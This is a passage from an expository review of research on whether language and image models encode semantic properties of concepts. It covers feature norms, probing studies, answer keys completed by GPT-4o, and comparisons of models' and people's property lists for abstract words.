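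Researchers can also train a probe to predict ratings. Oneata and colleagues trained regressions to predict the Binder ratings from embeddings and measured their typical error in rating points. *Where meaning lives* (2026) tests how well each layer of a model predicts 58 measures for 9,966 words. Most of these measures are human ratings or reaction data. Such studies test what information the model stores, even though the human data are explicit judgements.

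### Properties that nobody listed

Most of these tests need false properties as well as true ones. Researchers have usually counted every unlisted property as false, even though people leave out much of what they know. For example, the McRae norms list teeth as a property of tigers but not of cats. In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) found that people had listed "has a mouth" for only six of the 152 animals in the CSLB norms.

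True properties that people didn't list can badly distort a probe's score. Suppose a property is true of 100 concepts but people listed it for only 20. A perfect probe would identify all 100, but the researcher would count 80 of them as mistakes. Precision would be 0.20, recall 1 and F1 0.33.

Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019), in *Feature2Vec*, had this problem when they predicted properties from word embeddings. For new concepts from the CSLB norms, their best method recovered 44% of the listed properties on average. Many of the other predictions were reasonable, and they warn that a prediction missing from the norms isn't necessarily wrong. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the 56% that the method missed was a failure of the embeddings.

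Misra and colleagues filled gaps in the CSLB norms by hand, extending the coverage of 521 concepts. *COMPS* uses 3,645 properties from the extended norms. The additions depend on the judgement of a few researchers rather than on a language model.

Oneata and colleagues used GPT-4o to build a larger dataset called McRae×THINGS. They took the McRae properties that at least five concepts shared, merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", and kept 278. The concepts came from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects with photographs. They asked GPT-4o about all 515,412 combinations of object and property, giving it a short definition of each object. This cost about $128.

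To check the answers, the researchers took ten properties, one of each type, and looked at the concepts for which people had originally listed them. GPT-4o agreed in 94% to 100% of cases. This is good evidence that it seldom rejects properties people list, but the check can't detect false additions, because a model that answered yes to everything would have scored 100%. The number of things that taste good rose from 28 to 335, partly because THINGS has more than three times as many concepts as the McRae norms, and nobody knows how many of the additions people would accept.

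### Can a language model write the answer key?

GPT-4o and the language models that Oneata and colleagues tested all learned largely from text. If they share mistakes about how things smell, for example, GPT-4o would put those mistakes in the answer key and the other models would get credit for repeating them. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) applies a strict rule to a related problem. It accepts reference data derived from human judgements and rejects data derived from text. Under that rule, the completed answers in McRae×THINGS wouldn't count as human data, though people supplied the original properties.

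Some evidence suggests that a model's additions reflect what people know. Suresh and colleagues used two models to complete their own norms, which raised the average number of properties per concept from about 20 to about 700. They then chose 1,424 questions on which the original and completed norms gave different answers, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute (the completed norms' answer) or a geyser (the original norms' answer). People's majority answers agreed with the completed norms 86% of the time. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) reports a similar benefit for judgements about distantly related things.

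The original norms were a weak baseline, however, because 78% of their properties belonged to only one concept and so could not show similarity between concepts. Better similarity judgements also don't show that each added property is correct. The models' d′ was above 3, which is compatible with 75% hits and 1% false alarms. Each concept had about 8,200 candidate properties, most of them false, so a 1% false-alarm rate would add around 75 wrong properties per concept, several times as many as people listed.

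How much this matters depends on the research question. To test whether an embedding contains enough information to tell which animals lay eggs, researchers need a correct answer key, and a model can probably supply most of it. But they need people's answers to test whether a model agrees with people about what is dangerous or tastes good. Oneata and colleagues mention that whether a corkscrew is dangerous is arguable, yet the key has to label it one way or the other.

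The Leuven norms, from Belgium, include a human answer key, for which four people judged every combination of concept and property within each domain. *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing* (2023) lists 129 animals with 764 properties and 166 tools with 1,262, or more than 300,000 combinations. Human judgements on even a sample of combinations would help with McRae×THINGS. At the rate Suresh and colleagues paid, about $1.40 for 110 judgements, five judgements on each of 5,000 random combinations would cost a little over $300. If the sample included both yes and no answers from every property type, it would show whether GPT-4o is less reliable for some types than for others.

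### Choosing the wrong concepts

The difficulty of a test also depends on its negative examples, the concepts that lack the property. Almost any model can tell that a bear breathes and a bottle doesn't. It is harder to know that a walrus is a mammal and a shark isn't. For each correct concept in *COMPS*, Misra and colleagues chose negatives in four ways. For *zebra* and "has striped patterns", they were:

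| How they chose the negative | Result |
|---|---|
| Closest in a category hierarchy | horse |
| Most properties in common | deer |
| Most similar use in text | giraffe |
| At random | bat |

Similar negatives lowered the accuracy of the 22 models by as much as 25 percentage points. The best model, GPT-J, reached at most 76% with any of the three kinds of similar negatives, while the worst model reached 71% with random negatives. These models are small and old by today's standards, so their scores are more useful for judging the test than for judging current models.

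GPT-J scored the correct concept above all four negatives in 53% of cases. Misra and colleagues give chance as 6.25%, or 0.5 to the fourth power, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though they all use the same score for the correct concept. A model that gave the five concepts random scores would rank the correct one first a fifth of the time, so chance is closer to 20%. GPT-J is still well above that.

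In McRae×THINGS, every concept without the property is a negative. Most are easy to rule out, such as the hundreds of tools and vehicles in the test for "eats grass". In their property induction study, Misra and colleagues used equal numbers of concepts with the property and similar concepts without it. Always answering yes then gives an F1 of about 0.67, and the three models they trained to make these judgements reached 0.78 or 0.79. An F1 of 0.60 would be a failure on that test, though it was a good score in the earlier example, where the property was true of 10% of concepts.

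Properties missing from the norms also do more harm when the negatives are similar concepts. If the norms list "has teeth" for tigers but not for cats, the cat may well be the most similar concept without that property listed. A model that gives "has teeth" a higher probability after "a cat" than after "a tiger" would lose a point, although both sentences are true. Random negatives, such as a chair or a shirt, seldom cause this problem.

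## Which types of property can be read from a model's internal representations?

Probes recover properties that name a category, such as "is a mammal", more easily than most others. Researchers noticed this in 2015, and many of them took the poor results for colours and textures as a sign that a model can't learn from text what people learn by seeing and touching. Later tests make that explanation doubtful, because largely the same properties are easy or hard to recover from models trained only on photographs.

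### Categories before colours

The early tests used static word embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In 2015, Dana Rubinstein and three colleagues trained linear classifiers and regressions to predict a small subset of the McRae properties from these embeddings. According to *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), taxonomic properties such as being animate were easier to predict than colour or size.

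In *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, Lucy and Gauthier (2017) asked whether models that learn only from text are worse off for lacking physical experience. They tested several standard embeddings on two sets of feature norms. The embeddings failed on many salient perceptual properties but did better on encyclopaedic and taxonomic ones. Lucy and Gauthier took this as a reason to ground language learning in perception and action instead of relying on text alone.

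Tests with the Binder ratings gave similar results. In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, word embeddings predicted social and cognitive dimensions quite accurately. They were less accurate for emotion, perception, movement, space and time, though they did capture some perceptual information.

### Danger cuts across categories

Whether a property can be read from a model's representations may depend more on whether it affects what happens to a thing than on whether people perceive it. The danger tigers pose changes what people write about them, but a banana's colour makes little difference to what anyone does with it. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) tested this idea on static embeddings trained on a large collection of news articles.

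Sommerauer and Fokkens took properties from the CSLB norms and added examples that they or crowd workers had checked. For each property, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network, which can also use combinations of the numbers in an embedding. They compared both with a cruder method. For the property "dangerous", for example, this method averages the embeddings of known dangerous things and counts the words closest to that average as dangerous. It works if dangerous things have similar embeddings. They argue that if only the trained probes work, the embedding probably contains the property itself.

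The table gives F1 scores for eight of the properties. The last column gives the F1 score for always answering yes, which follows from the share of examples that have the property.

| Property | Examples with it | Closest words | Best probe | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is used in cooking | 70% | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| is dangerous | 63% | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| kills | 59% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
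| is black | 32% | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| is red | 27% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| is yellow | 26% | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| is made of wood | 24% | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| has wheels | 18% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

As Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted, the probes did well on danger and cooking and badly on red and yellow. The probes did better than expected on black and wood, which the researchers attribute to their negative examples. Many of the negative examples for wood were animals and food, so a probe could succeed by telling those from everything else.

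The probe does better on danger than on colour, but by much less than the raw scores suggest. Most of the examples for danger were dangerous, so always answering yes scores 0.77, and the probe closes about 47% of the gap between that and a perfect score. The corresponding figures are 39% for yellow and 21% for red. Always answering yes also beats the crude method on danger, so a probe that beats the crude method there hasn't achieved much.

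The probes' individual answers are more convincing. In a smaller test set labelled by crowd workers, the probes classified a rhinoceros as dangerous but not a giraffe or a zebra. They also classified cocaine as dangerous, although its embedding is far from those of the weapons that dominated the examples. The neural network correctly classified an imitation pistol and a screwdriver as not dangerous. A probe that had learned only "weapon" or "animal" couldn't make these distinctions. These are selected cases, but they show that static embeddings contain at least some information about danger that applies across categories.

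### Do sentence probabilities give the same order?

Misra and colleagues broke down their results on *COMPS* by the five CSLB types. That test compares the probabilities of sentences and doesn't look inside the embeddings, so it avoids the problems of training a probe. These are the highest scores that any of the 22 models reached:

| Type | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | is a vehicle | 71% |
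| Functional | can keep the body warm | 57% |
| Visual perceptual | has webbed feet | 50% |
| Encyclopaedic | uses electricity | 48% |
| Other perceptual | makes grunting sounds | 43% |

A model is scored as correct only if it gives the property a higher probability after the right concept than after each of four wrong ones. All five results are well above chance, whether chance is 6.25% or 20%.

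Taxonomic properties again score highest. Visual properties score slightly higher than encyclopaedic ones, so there is no general weakness on perceptual properties. Misra and colleagues note that the gap between perceptual and other properties is smaller than in most earlier work.

Taxonomic properties probably lead partly because of how the wrong concepts were chosen. The more closely a property follows the category hierarchy, the easier its wrong answers are to rule out. For "has striped patterns", the wrong answer closest to a zebra in the hierarchy was a horse, which is a very similar animal. For "is a mammal", every wrong answer must be a non-mammal, so even the closest one is further from the zebra.

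### Photographs work about as well as text

If a lack of sensory experience explains the early results, models that learn from images should do well where word embeddings do badly. Oneata and colleagues tested this with sixteen trained models and one untrained model on their McRae×THINGS dataset. Its 278 properties fall into ten types, of which seven are sensory and the others are functional, encyclopaedic and taxonomic. Each score is the average selectivity, which is the probe's F1 minus the F1 of guessing based only on how common the property is.

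| Model | What it learned from | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | nothing | 0.154 |
| Max ViT, smaller dataset | photographs with category labels | 0.290 |
| ViT-MAE | photographs | 0.356 |
| GloVe | text | 0.391 |
| FastText | text | 0.402 |
| CLIP, text part | captions with their photographs | 0.430 |
| Max ViT, larger dataset | photographs with category labels | 0.433 |
| Numberbatch | text and a database of facts | 0.441 |
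| DINOv2 | photographs | 0.445 |
| LLaVA-1.5, image part | photographs with text | 0.450 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, image part | photographs with text | 0.468 |
| Swin-V2 | photographs | 0.470 |
| CLIP, image part | photographs with captions | 0.484 |
| Gemma | text | 0.498 |
| PaliGemma, image part | photographs with text | 0.499 |
| SigLIP | photographs with captions | 0.501 |

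Gemma clearly outperforms the static embeddings GloVe, FastText and Numberbatch. Some of this lead may come from length, because a GloVe embedding has 300 numbers and Gemma's has 2,048, which gives a linear probe more features to use. But the untrained image model's results show that length alone is not enough to do well. Gemma and SigLIP, the best text and image models, perform almost equally well.

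Taxonomic properties, visible motion and taste were the easiest types to predict. The image models, especially those also trained on text, generally beat the static embeddings and, to some extent, Gemma and DeBERTa. This advantage is unsurprising for colour.

Oneata and colleagues were surprised to see the same pattern for functional and encyclopaedic properties, which should be easier to learn from text than from images. A sentence about a knife is likely to mention cutting, but a photograph of a knife on a table doesn't show how people use it. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images, so it never received a word for a knife or for cutting, yet it scored higher than all three sets of static embeddings. Swin-V2 scored higher still. Oneata and colleagues describe it as also trained without labels, but the downloadable version they list appears to have been trained to sort images into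 labelled categories, so DINOv2 is the safer example.

An image model could represent what an object is used for because things with the same use often look alike. Most objects with a thin metal blade are for cutting, so a probe that detects blades will predict "used for cutting" fairly well. An object's surroundings also help, but they sometimes cause errors. Probes on two image models predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths usually include a table.

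The scores for four individual properties show how little the source of the training data often matters:

| Property | Type | Swin-V2 (images) | CLIP (images with captions) | Gemma (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | visual | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.757 |
| tastes sweet | taste | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.718 |
| made of wood | visual | 0.461 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| is dangerous | encyclopaedic | 0.387 | 0.448 | 0.510 |

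Scores vary much more between properties than between models. Gemma does slightly better than the image models on wood, although wood is a visual property. Text has a clear advantage only on danger, where it scores 0.12 higher than Swin-V2. This fits Sommerauer and Fokkens's idea that text records the properties that matter for how things interact.

### Sweetness or food?

Taste is one of the easiest property types to read from the models' representations, but the dataset has only two taste properties, "tastes good" and "tastes sweet", and a probe can do well on both just by recognising food. Many of the motion properties likewise belong only to animals. This close link to taxonomic categories may explain why taste and motion properties score almost as well as taxonomic ones in this dataset.

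To check how general the problem is, Oneata and colleagues calculated what share of the concepts with each property belong to a single broad category. They then correlated this share with the probe's score across the properties. For most of the trained models, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6. Gemma's was 0.54, so overlap with one category accounts for about 29% of the variation in its scores (0.54²). The untrained image model had a correlation of 0.34, so some of the relation exists without training.

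The correlation shows that category overlap matters, but it doesn't rule out that the probes detect other things too. The measure is also incomplete, because it shows only how many of the right concepts a guess based on the category would find. Oneata and colleagues describe it as showing how precise the guess would be, which it doesn't measure.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 concepts, of which 200 are foods, and only foods taste sweet. The overlap is 100% however many foods are sweet. If 50 are sweet, a probe that labels every food, and nothing else, as sweet has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40 and its selectivity 0.35. If 150 are sweet, its precision is 0.75, its F1 0.86 and its selectivity 0.71. Gemma's score on "tastes sweet" was close to the second case. Whether that score is evidence that the probe detects sweetness rather than just food therefore depends on how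 many foods the answer key counts as sweet.

A proper control would score a classifier given only each concept's broad category, and subtract that score from the probe's for every property. It would also test the probe within a category, such as on telling sweet foods from sour and salty ones. For a property that cuts across categories, such as being dangerous, researchers could train a probe with weapons as the dangerous examples and test it on animals and drugs. If it still worked, it would have learned more than the weapon category.

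All of this needs a dataset with reliable answers for closely related concepts, where the gaps in feature norms are most harmful. *Towards Interpretable, Data-derived Distributional Semantic Representations for Reasoning* (Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen, 2019) proposed building such a dataset by choosing positive and negative examples according to how each property relates to the concept.

In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) found a way to test within categories without training a probe. To rank animals by size, they draw a line through the embedding space from words like *small* to words like *big* and see where each animal falls along it. In an invented example where embeddings have only two numbers, *small* is (1, 1) and *big* is (3, 2), so the direction of the line is the difference, (2, 1). If *mouse* is (1, 2) and *horse* is (4, 1), multiplying each animal's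 numbers by the corresponding numbers in the direction and adding the results gives 4 for the mouse (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) and 9 for the horse (2 × 4 + 1 × 1), so the horse ranks as bigger.

Grand and colleagues applied this method to GloVe embeddings in nine categories, including animals, clothing, sports and cities, with properties such as size, temperature, loudness, danger and intelligence. For each combination, 25 people rated the same items on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that positions on the line predicted these ratings across a wide range of categories and properties.

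Correctly ranking animals by size is better evidence than a high probe score that word embeddings contain some perceptual information, because knowing that something is an animal doesn't help to rank it among animals. Category is still partly a confound, since size also varies with narrower categories. An embedding that separates insects from mammals would get much of the ranking right without any finer information about size.

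### Why would perceptual properties score lower?

The usual explanation is reporting bias, the tendency of people to leave the obvious out of what they write. They have little reason to write that strawberries are red, since their readers know it, but they do write that a batch was delicious. A model that learns from text would then have too little evidence about how things look.

Yang and colleagues asked models for the typical colour of 109 things, with eleven colours to choose from. The small language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 put the right colour first for 44% to 49% of the things. Counting how often each colour word comes directly before the noun in a large collection of text did as well as BERT, at 44%. GPT-3, a much larger language model, reached 74%, and CLIP, which had learned from captioned images, reached 84%. So text must contain a lot of information about colour, even if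 small models don't extract it.

They also compared the models on the most and least concrete property that people had listed for each thing, such as "yellow" and "annoying" for a dandelion. CLIP did better on the concrete properties, and the small language models did better on the abstract ones. GPT-3 was the only language model that did better on the concrete ones. Only GPT-3 had an example in its prompt, so its lead may not come from size alone. It was also unreliable, giving "tart, acidic, sweet, juicy, smooth", in that order, for twenty different nouns, mostly fruits but also *cap* and *cape*.

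People also leave obvious properties out of feature norms, which lowers a model's score even if the model knows those properties. Misra and colleagues suspect they found such a small perceptual gap because they had added missing properties to the CSLB norms before building *COMPS*. Earlier studies may therefore have underestimated what the models knew.

Gaps in the norms can't be the whole explanation, however, because taxonomic properties have gaps too. People wrote that a falcon is a bird, for example, but not that it is an animal. And taxonomic properties were still among the easiest in McRae×THINGS, where GPT-4o had judged every combination of concept and property.

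The probe may also be too weak. A linear probe adds up weighted numbers, so it misses information that lies in combinations of them. Sommerauer and Fokkens print scores for 47 properties from the uncorrected CSLB norms, with both a linear probe and a neural network. Averaging them by type gives:

| Type | Properties | Similarity of the concepts | F1, linear | F1, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
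| Functional | 7 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Taxonomic | 7 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Parts | 11 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Encyclopaedic | 5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Other visual | 12 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Other senses | 5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The neural network scores 0.12 higher than linear probes on visual properties such as colours and 0.14 higher on properties of the other senses, but hardly any higher on functional and taxonomic properties. Linear probes therefore overstate the gap between perceptual properties and these other types, though the gap is large with either method.

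The third column gives the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of concepts that share a property. It is higher for functional and taxonomic properties, so the types that score best also tend to be those whose concepts already have similar embeddings. Encyclopaedic properties are an exception, because their concepts are about as varied as those that share a colour, yet the linear probe scores almost twice as high on them as on colour. With five properties this could be luck, but it is what one would expect if text contains more information about danger and price than about colour.

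A method can also predict properties well without showing much about what an embedding contains. Rosenfeld and Erk (2022), in *An analysis of property inference methods*, compared methods that earlier studies had used separately. Label propagation, which gives a word the properties of words that people use in similar ways, performed best. They illustrate inference from similarity with *dog*, which people use more like *cat* than like *truck*. This correctly suggests that a dog has claws and is a pet, but wrongly suggests that it meows. Similarity is a good way to predict properties, but it can't show that an embedding represents a particular property.

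Oneata and colleagues used only linear probes, because most of their properties had too few positive examples to train more flexible ones. Their image models also help to choose between the explanations. If the main problem were that text omits the obvious, models trained on photographs shouldn't share it, because a photograph of a strawberry shows its colour even if nobody would think to mention it. Weak probes, errors in the answer key and overlap with categories would affect both image and language models.

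They found that scores were correlated across properties for all the reasonably good models, although two language models or two image models agreed more closely than a language model and an image model. "Is mammal" was the easiest property for both kinds of model, and "different sizes" was consistently the hardest. The order of difficulty therefore seems to come mostly from the properties and how researchers test them, and less from what text leaves out. Reporting bias remains a good explanation for the small language models' colour results.

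The language models in these probing studies are all much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The version of Gemma that Oneata and colleagues tested has two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest model in the full *COMPS* test has six billion. Outside researchers can't train probes on the chatbots of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't release their models' internal numbers, but they can train them on large models whose weights anyone can download. Testing those models within categories, with answers checked by people, would show whether the perceptual gap in them is real.

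## Do models list the same types of property as people?

Probes can't show which properties a model would mention on its own. When models do the property listing task, their lists for everyday objects can contain much the same mix of property types as people's. For abstract words such as *justice*, models give more word associations and mention fewer feelings than people do. For a particular word, the types a model uses also match people's only weakly.

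### An early success with objects

In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hannes Hansen and Martin Hebart (2022) had GPT-3 describe the 1,854 objects in the THINGS collection. GPT-3 worked by continuing a text, so they showed it three questions such as "What are the properties of a chair?", each with an answer from the McRae norms, and then asked about a new object. They repeated this 30 times with different examples, much as human norms combine the answers of about 30 people.

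GPT-3 listed far more properties per object than people did. After Hansen and Hebart removed rare answers, 67 remained, compared with 36 in the CSLB norms and 13 in the McRae norms. They sorted samples from all three sets into types by hand and found a similar mix, with many encyclopaedic properties and fewer perceptual ones. GPT-3 gave more functional properties than the CSLB participants, but its mix was closer to that of the McRae norms.

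The lists also predicted which objects people consider similar. For the 317 objects in all three sets, similarities based on GPT-3's properties correlated with people's judgements at 0.62, compared with 0.63 for the CSLB norms and 0.56 for the McRae norms. The sets differed slightly within categories, with farm animals closer together in GPT-3's lists and dangerous animals closer together in the CSLB norms.

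Hansen and Hebart warn that GPT-3's answers may have imitated the three examples in its prompt rather than reflected what it had learned about objects. The examples came from the McRae norms, so imitation would also explain why GPT-3's mix of property types was closer to those norms than to the CSLB norms. A researcher could test this by using only functional properties in the examples and checking whether such properties then made up more of GPT-3's answers.

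The study's cleaning rules also removed every one-word answer. That would include "hive" for *bee*, so the study couldn't have detected an excess of lexical properties.

### When people write the properties and models judge them

Suresh and colleagues objected that language models list more than a typical person knows and sometimes invent properties. For their 2025 norms, they took all the properties from people and used models only to judge which concepts each one was true of.

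Fifty online workers each described up to 75 of the 786 concepts, so on average no more than five people described each one. The researchers merged phrases that meant nearly the same thing and kept a random sample of about 8,200 properties. They also had 556 people judge 10,545 concept-property pairs, and used the unanimous judgements to choose the models.

The open model Flan-T5 then judged the 6.4 million combinations that no participant had listed, and accepted 534,010 of them. Because Flan-T5 accepts too many, GPT-4o checked each of these, and a property was added only if both models accepted it. Such a step can add true properties that people leave out. For example, people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but not for cellos, though most agree when asked that it's true of a cello too.

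Flan-T5 accepted 679 properties per concept. Adding the 20 or so that people had listed gives about 699, which nearly matches the published average of about 700 for the completed norms. Either GPT-4o rejected very few of the properties Flan-T5 had accepted, or the published average dates from before GPT-4o's check.

The completed norms predicted people's similarity judgements better than both the original lists and FastText's static word embeddings, which agreed with people on 60% of the same test questions. But people wrote all the properties, so the study can't show which types a model would list by itself.

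### Twenty-one models and two sets of abstract words

Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models, ranging from small open ones to leading models of early 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model did both listing tasks ten times.

The first set of words was 293 of Harpaintner and colleagues' abstract German nouns, translated into English. The property types were their four main ones: sensorimotor properties, internal states and emotions, social constellations, and verbal associations.

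The other set of words, from *Conceptual structure of emotions* (Kelly, Kenett and colleagues, 2024), has 236 abstract words, half of them for emotions, and 119 concrete words for comparison. The models gave five properties for each word, and coders classified each property as taxonomic, entity, situational or introspective.

Each score in the table is a correlation with people's shares across the words, averaged over the four types.

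| | Harpaintner, abstract | Kelly, abstract | Kelly, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.375 | 0.361 | 0.531 |
| Average of the 21 models | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Worst model | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.287 |
| Human ceiling | 0.974 | 0.909 | 0.920 or 0.968 |

The study reports the best score on Kelly's abstract words as about 0.33 in its main text but 0.361 in its full results. It also reports the ceiling for concrete words as both 0.920 and 0.968. Neither discrepancy changes the overall findings.

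On the Harpaintner task, all the models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. Their overall shares of sensorimotor and social properties were closer to people's.

*The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025), a small study in Slovene, found a similar preference for links between words in three models. It compared the models' associations for 40 emotionally charged words with those of Slovene speakers. For "dangerous", the models' answers included "risky", "hazardous" and "danger", while people's included "man" and "dog". Vintar and Javoršek judged the kinds of answer by inspection, without fully coding them, so this is supporting evidence at most.

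They also found that the models' answers to negative words were more negative than people's. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), the models' answers averaged between 0.25 and 0.29, and people's averaged 0.37. The models can give more negative answers and still list fewer internal states, because a word like "hazardous" is negative but doesn't report a feeling.

### Similar totals can hide a poor match

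A model can use each type as often as people do overall and still use it for the wrong words. Here are invented shares of internal states for three words:

| Word | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| grief | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| trade | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| theory | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The averages are identical, but the correlation is −0.76. People mention feelings mostly for *grief*, which is where the model mentions them least.

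The models' overall share of sensorimotor properties was close to people's, but no model's correlation with people on this type exceeded 0.351. Social properties had the highest correlations for most models, between 0.230 and 0.462. Verbal associations had some of the lowest, between 0.116 and 0.288. The models therefore matched people poorly on which words prompted verbal associations, and they also overused this type overall.

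Hansen and Hebart compared only the overall mix of types, so their result doesn't show how well GPT-3 matched people on each object. Scores on Kelly's concrete words suggest that the match may have been loose, since the best of 21 much newer models scored only 0.531 on them.

All 21 models did better on concrete words than on Kelly's abstract ones, but their average of 0.43 on concrete words is still less than half of either ceiling. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the higher concrete scores that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

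### How high could a model be expected to score?

The human ceiling estimates how well two independent groups of the same size would agree.

For each word in the Kelly task, Chlapanis and colleagues randomly split the 30 or so people who had described it into two halves. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the correlations between the halves.

Averages from 15 people are noisier than averages from 30, so this correlation is too low for the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

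full-group correlation = 2 × half-group correlation / (1 + half-group correlation)

The ceiling of 0.909 for abstract words corresponds to a correlation of about 0.833 between the halves, since 2 × 0.833 / 1.833 = 0.909.

For the Harpaintner words, Chlapanis and colleagues worked from averages and standard deviations. They first estimated the reliability of a single participant, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between words rather than between people. A more general version of the formula then gives the reliability of an average over N people:

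group reliability = N × single reliability / (1 + (N − 1) × single reliability)

This method works well on Kelly's data, but the ceiling of 0.974 it gave for the Harpaintner words is hard to believe. Only ten people described each word, so a single person's reliability would have to be 0.79, because 10 × 0.79 / (1 + 9 × 0.79) = 0.974. Yet each person wrote only three or four properties per word, so one different answer could change a type's share of that person's answers by 25 or 33 percentage points.

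A rough calculation puts the ceiling for verbal associations at around 0.75, lower than the published estimate of 0.992. Ten people who produce an average of 3.37 properties each give about 34 answers per word. If 26% of answers are verbal associations and each answer is independent, a word's share has a standard error of √(0.26 × 0.74 / 34), or about 0.075. Harpaintner and colleagues' figures imply that the shares varied across words with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Chance would therefore account for about a quarter of the variance (0.075² / 0.15²), and the remaining three quarters is the ceiling.

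The independence assumption is crude, since giving one association may make a person more or less likely to give another. Still, the ceiling should probably be lower on the Harpaintner task than on the Kelly task, which had about four times as many answers per word. A ceiling of 0.75 would make the gap considerably smaller than Chlapanis and colleagues report, but that ceiling would still be twice the best model's score.

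### Do larger models come closer to people?

Chlapanis and colleagues found no tendency for larger models to match people better on abstract words. Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 0.373 on the Harpaintner task, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.301 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.264. This suggests that the poor match isn't due to a lack of capability.

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides size, so comparisons within a family show the effect of size more clearly. The table gives the score of the smallest model in each family, then the score of the largest. Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the Gemini and Claude models, so the table orders those models by their position in each company's product range.

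| Family | Harpaintner, abstract | Kelly, abstract | Kelly, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.283, 0.375 | 0.178, 0.232 | 0.344, 0.469 |
| Qwen3 (4B, 8B) | 0.314, 0.373 | 0.218, 0.317 | 0.316, 0.417 |
| Qwen3-VL (4B, 30B) | 0.295, 0.292 | 0.186, 0.237 | 0.352, 0.452 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 0.270, 0.196 | 0.309, 0.259 | 0.423, 0.447 |
| GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | 0.302, 0.199 | 0.212, 0.181 | 0.287, 0.401 |
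| Gemini 2.5 (Flash-Lite, Flash) | 0.348, 0.296 | 0.361, 0.199 | 0.488, 0.531 |
| Gemini 3.1 (Flash-Lite, Pro) | 0.223, 0.256 | 0.241, 0.170 | 0.465, 0.526 |
| Claude (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6) | 0.257, 0.264 | 0.271, 0.241 | 0.358, 0.467 |

On abstract words, the larger model scored higher in four of the eight families on the Harpaintner task and in three on the Kelly task, about what chance would give. On concrete words, it scored higher in all eight. This is better evidence that abstract words are a special problem than the difference in average scores, because increasing a model's size seems to help it match people on concrete words like *table* but not on abstract words like *justice*.

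However, small differences between individual models mean little. Chlapanis and colleagues ran the smallest Gemma model 100 times on the Harpaintner task to see how much the number of runs affects the score. Ten runs drawn from these gave an average score of 0.309, whereas the same model scored 0.270 with ten runs in the main comparison.

### Why do the models resemble one another?

For abstract words, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correlated much more with one another than with people, although different companies developed them. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that current models share a way of describing abstract concepts that differs systematically from people's.

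Part of the resemblance among the models could come from the procedure. The same model coder sorted all the language models' answers, while human coders had sorted the people's answers, so any tendencies in the model coder's sorting would make the models look more alike. On the Harpaintner task, the models were also all given the same English words, while the participants had read German ones.

The coders were divided in the same way for the concrete words, but there the models correlated with people about as well as with one another. The use of different coders therefore can't explain the whole pattern unless coders disagree much more about abstract words. That is possible, given how often they confuse introspective and situational properties.

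### Did translation cause the gap?

The translated words given to models may not mean the same as the originals given to participants. For instance, the example in the models' instructions lists "hug, friends, joy, sun" for *sympathy*. Joy and sun fit the German word *Sympathie*, which usually means liking someone, but the English word more often means compassion for someone who is suffering.

Harpaintner and colleagues dropped three German words because they were ambiguous, but translation can introduce new ambiguities. Their list includes *present*, presumably meaning the current time. A model could reasonably take it to mean a gift and list ribbons and wrapping paper, which would count as sensorimotor properties.

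The Kelly task involved no translation, since its participants were native English speakers and the models got the same English words. The models' average score was slightly lower there than on the Harpaintner task, so translation can't be the main reason for the weak match. It may still have lowered the Harpaintner scores. Researchers could measure its effect by giving the 293 translations to English speakers and comparing their answers with those of the German participants.

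### Did the instructions cause it?

The models' instructions for the Harpaintner task differed slightly from people's. The participants saw two examples, one of which was *hallucination*, with the sensory properties "colorful", "loud" and "hearing voices". The models' example had one property of each main type, including one verbal association. If a model had copied that balance, a quarter of its answers would have been verbal associations, almost exactly the human share of 26%. Copying the example therefore can't explain why the models' share was well above the human one.

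People could also skip a word or write fewer than four properties, whereas the models had to give exactly four. If a person would have stopped at three, a model's fourth answer might well be a loose association.

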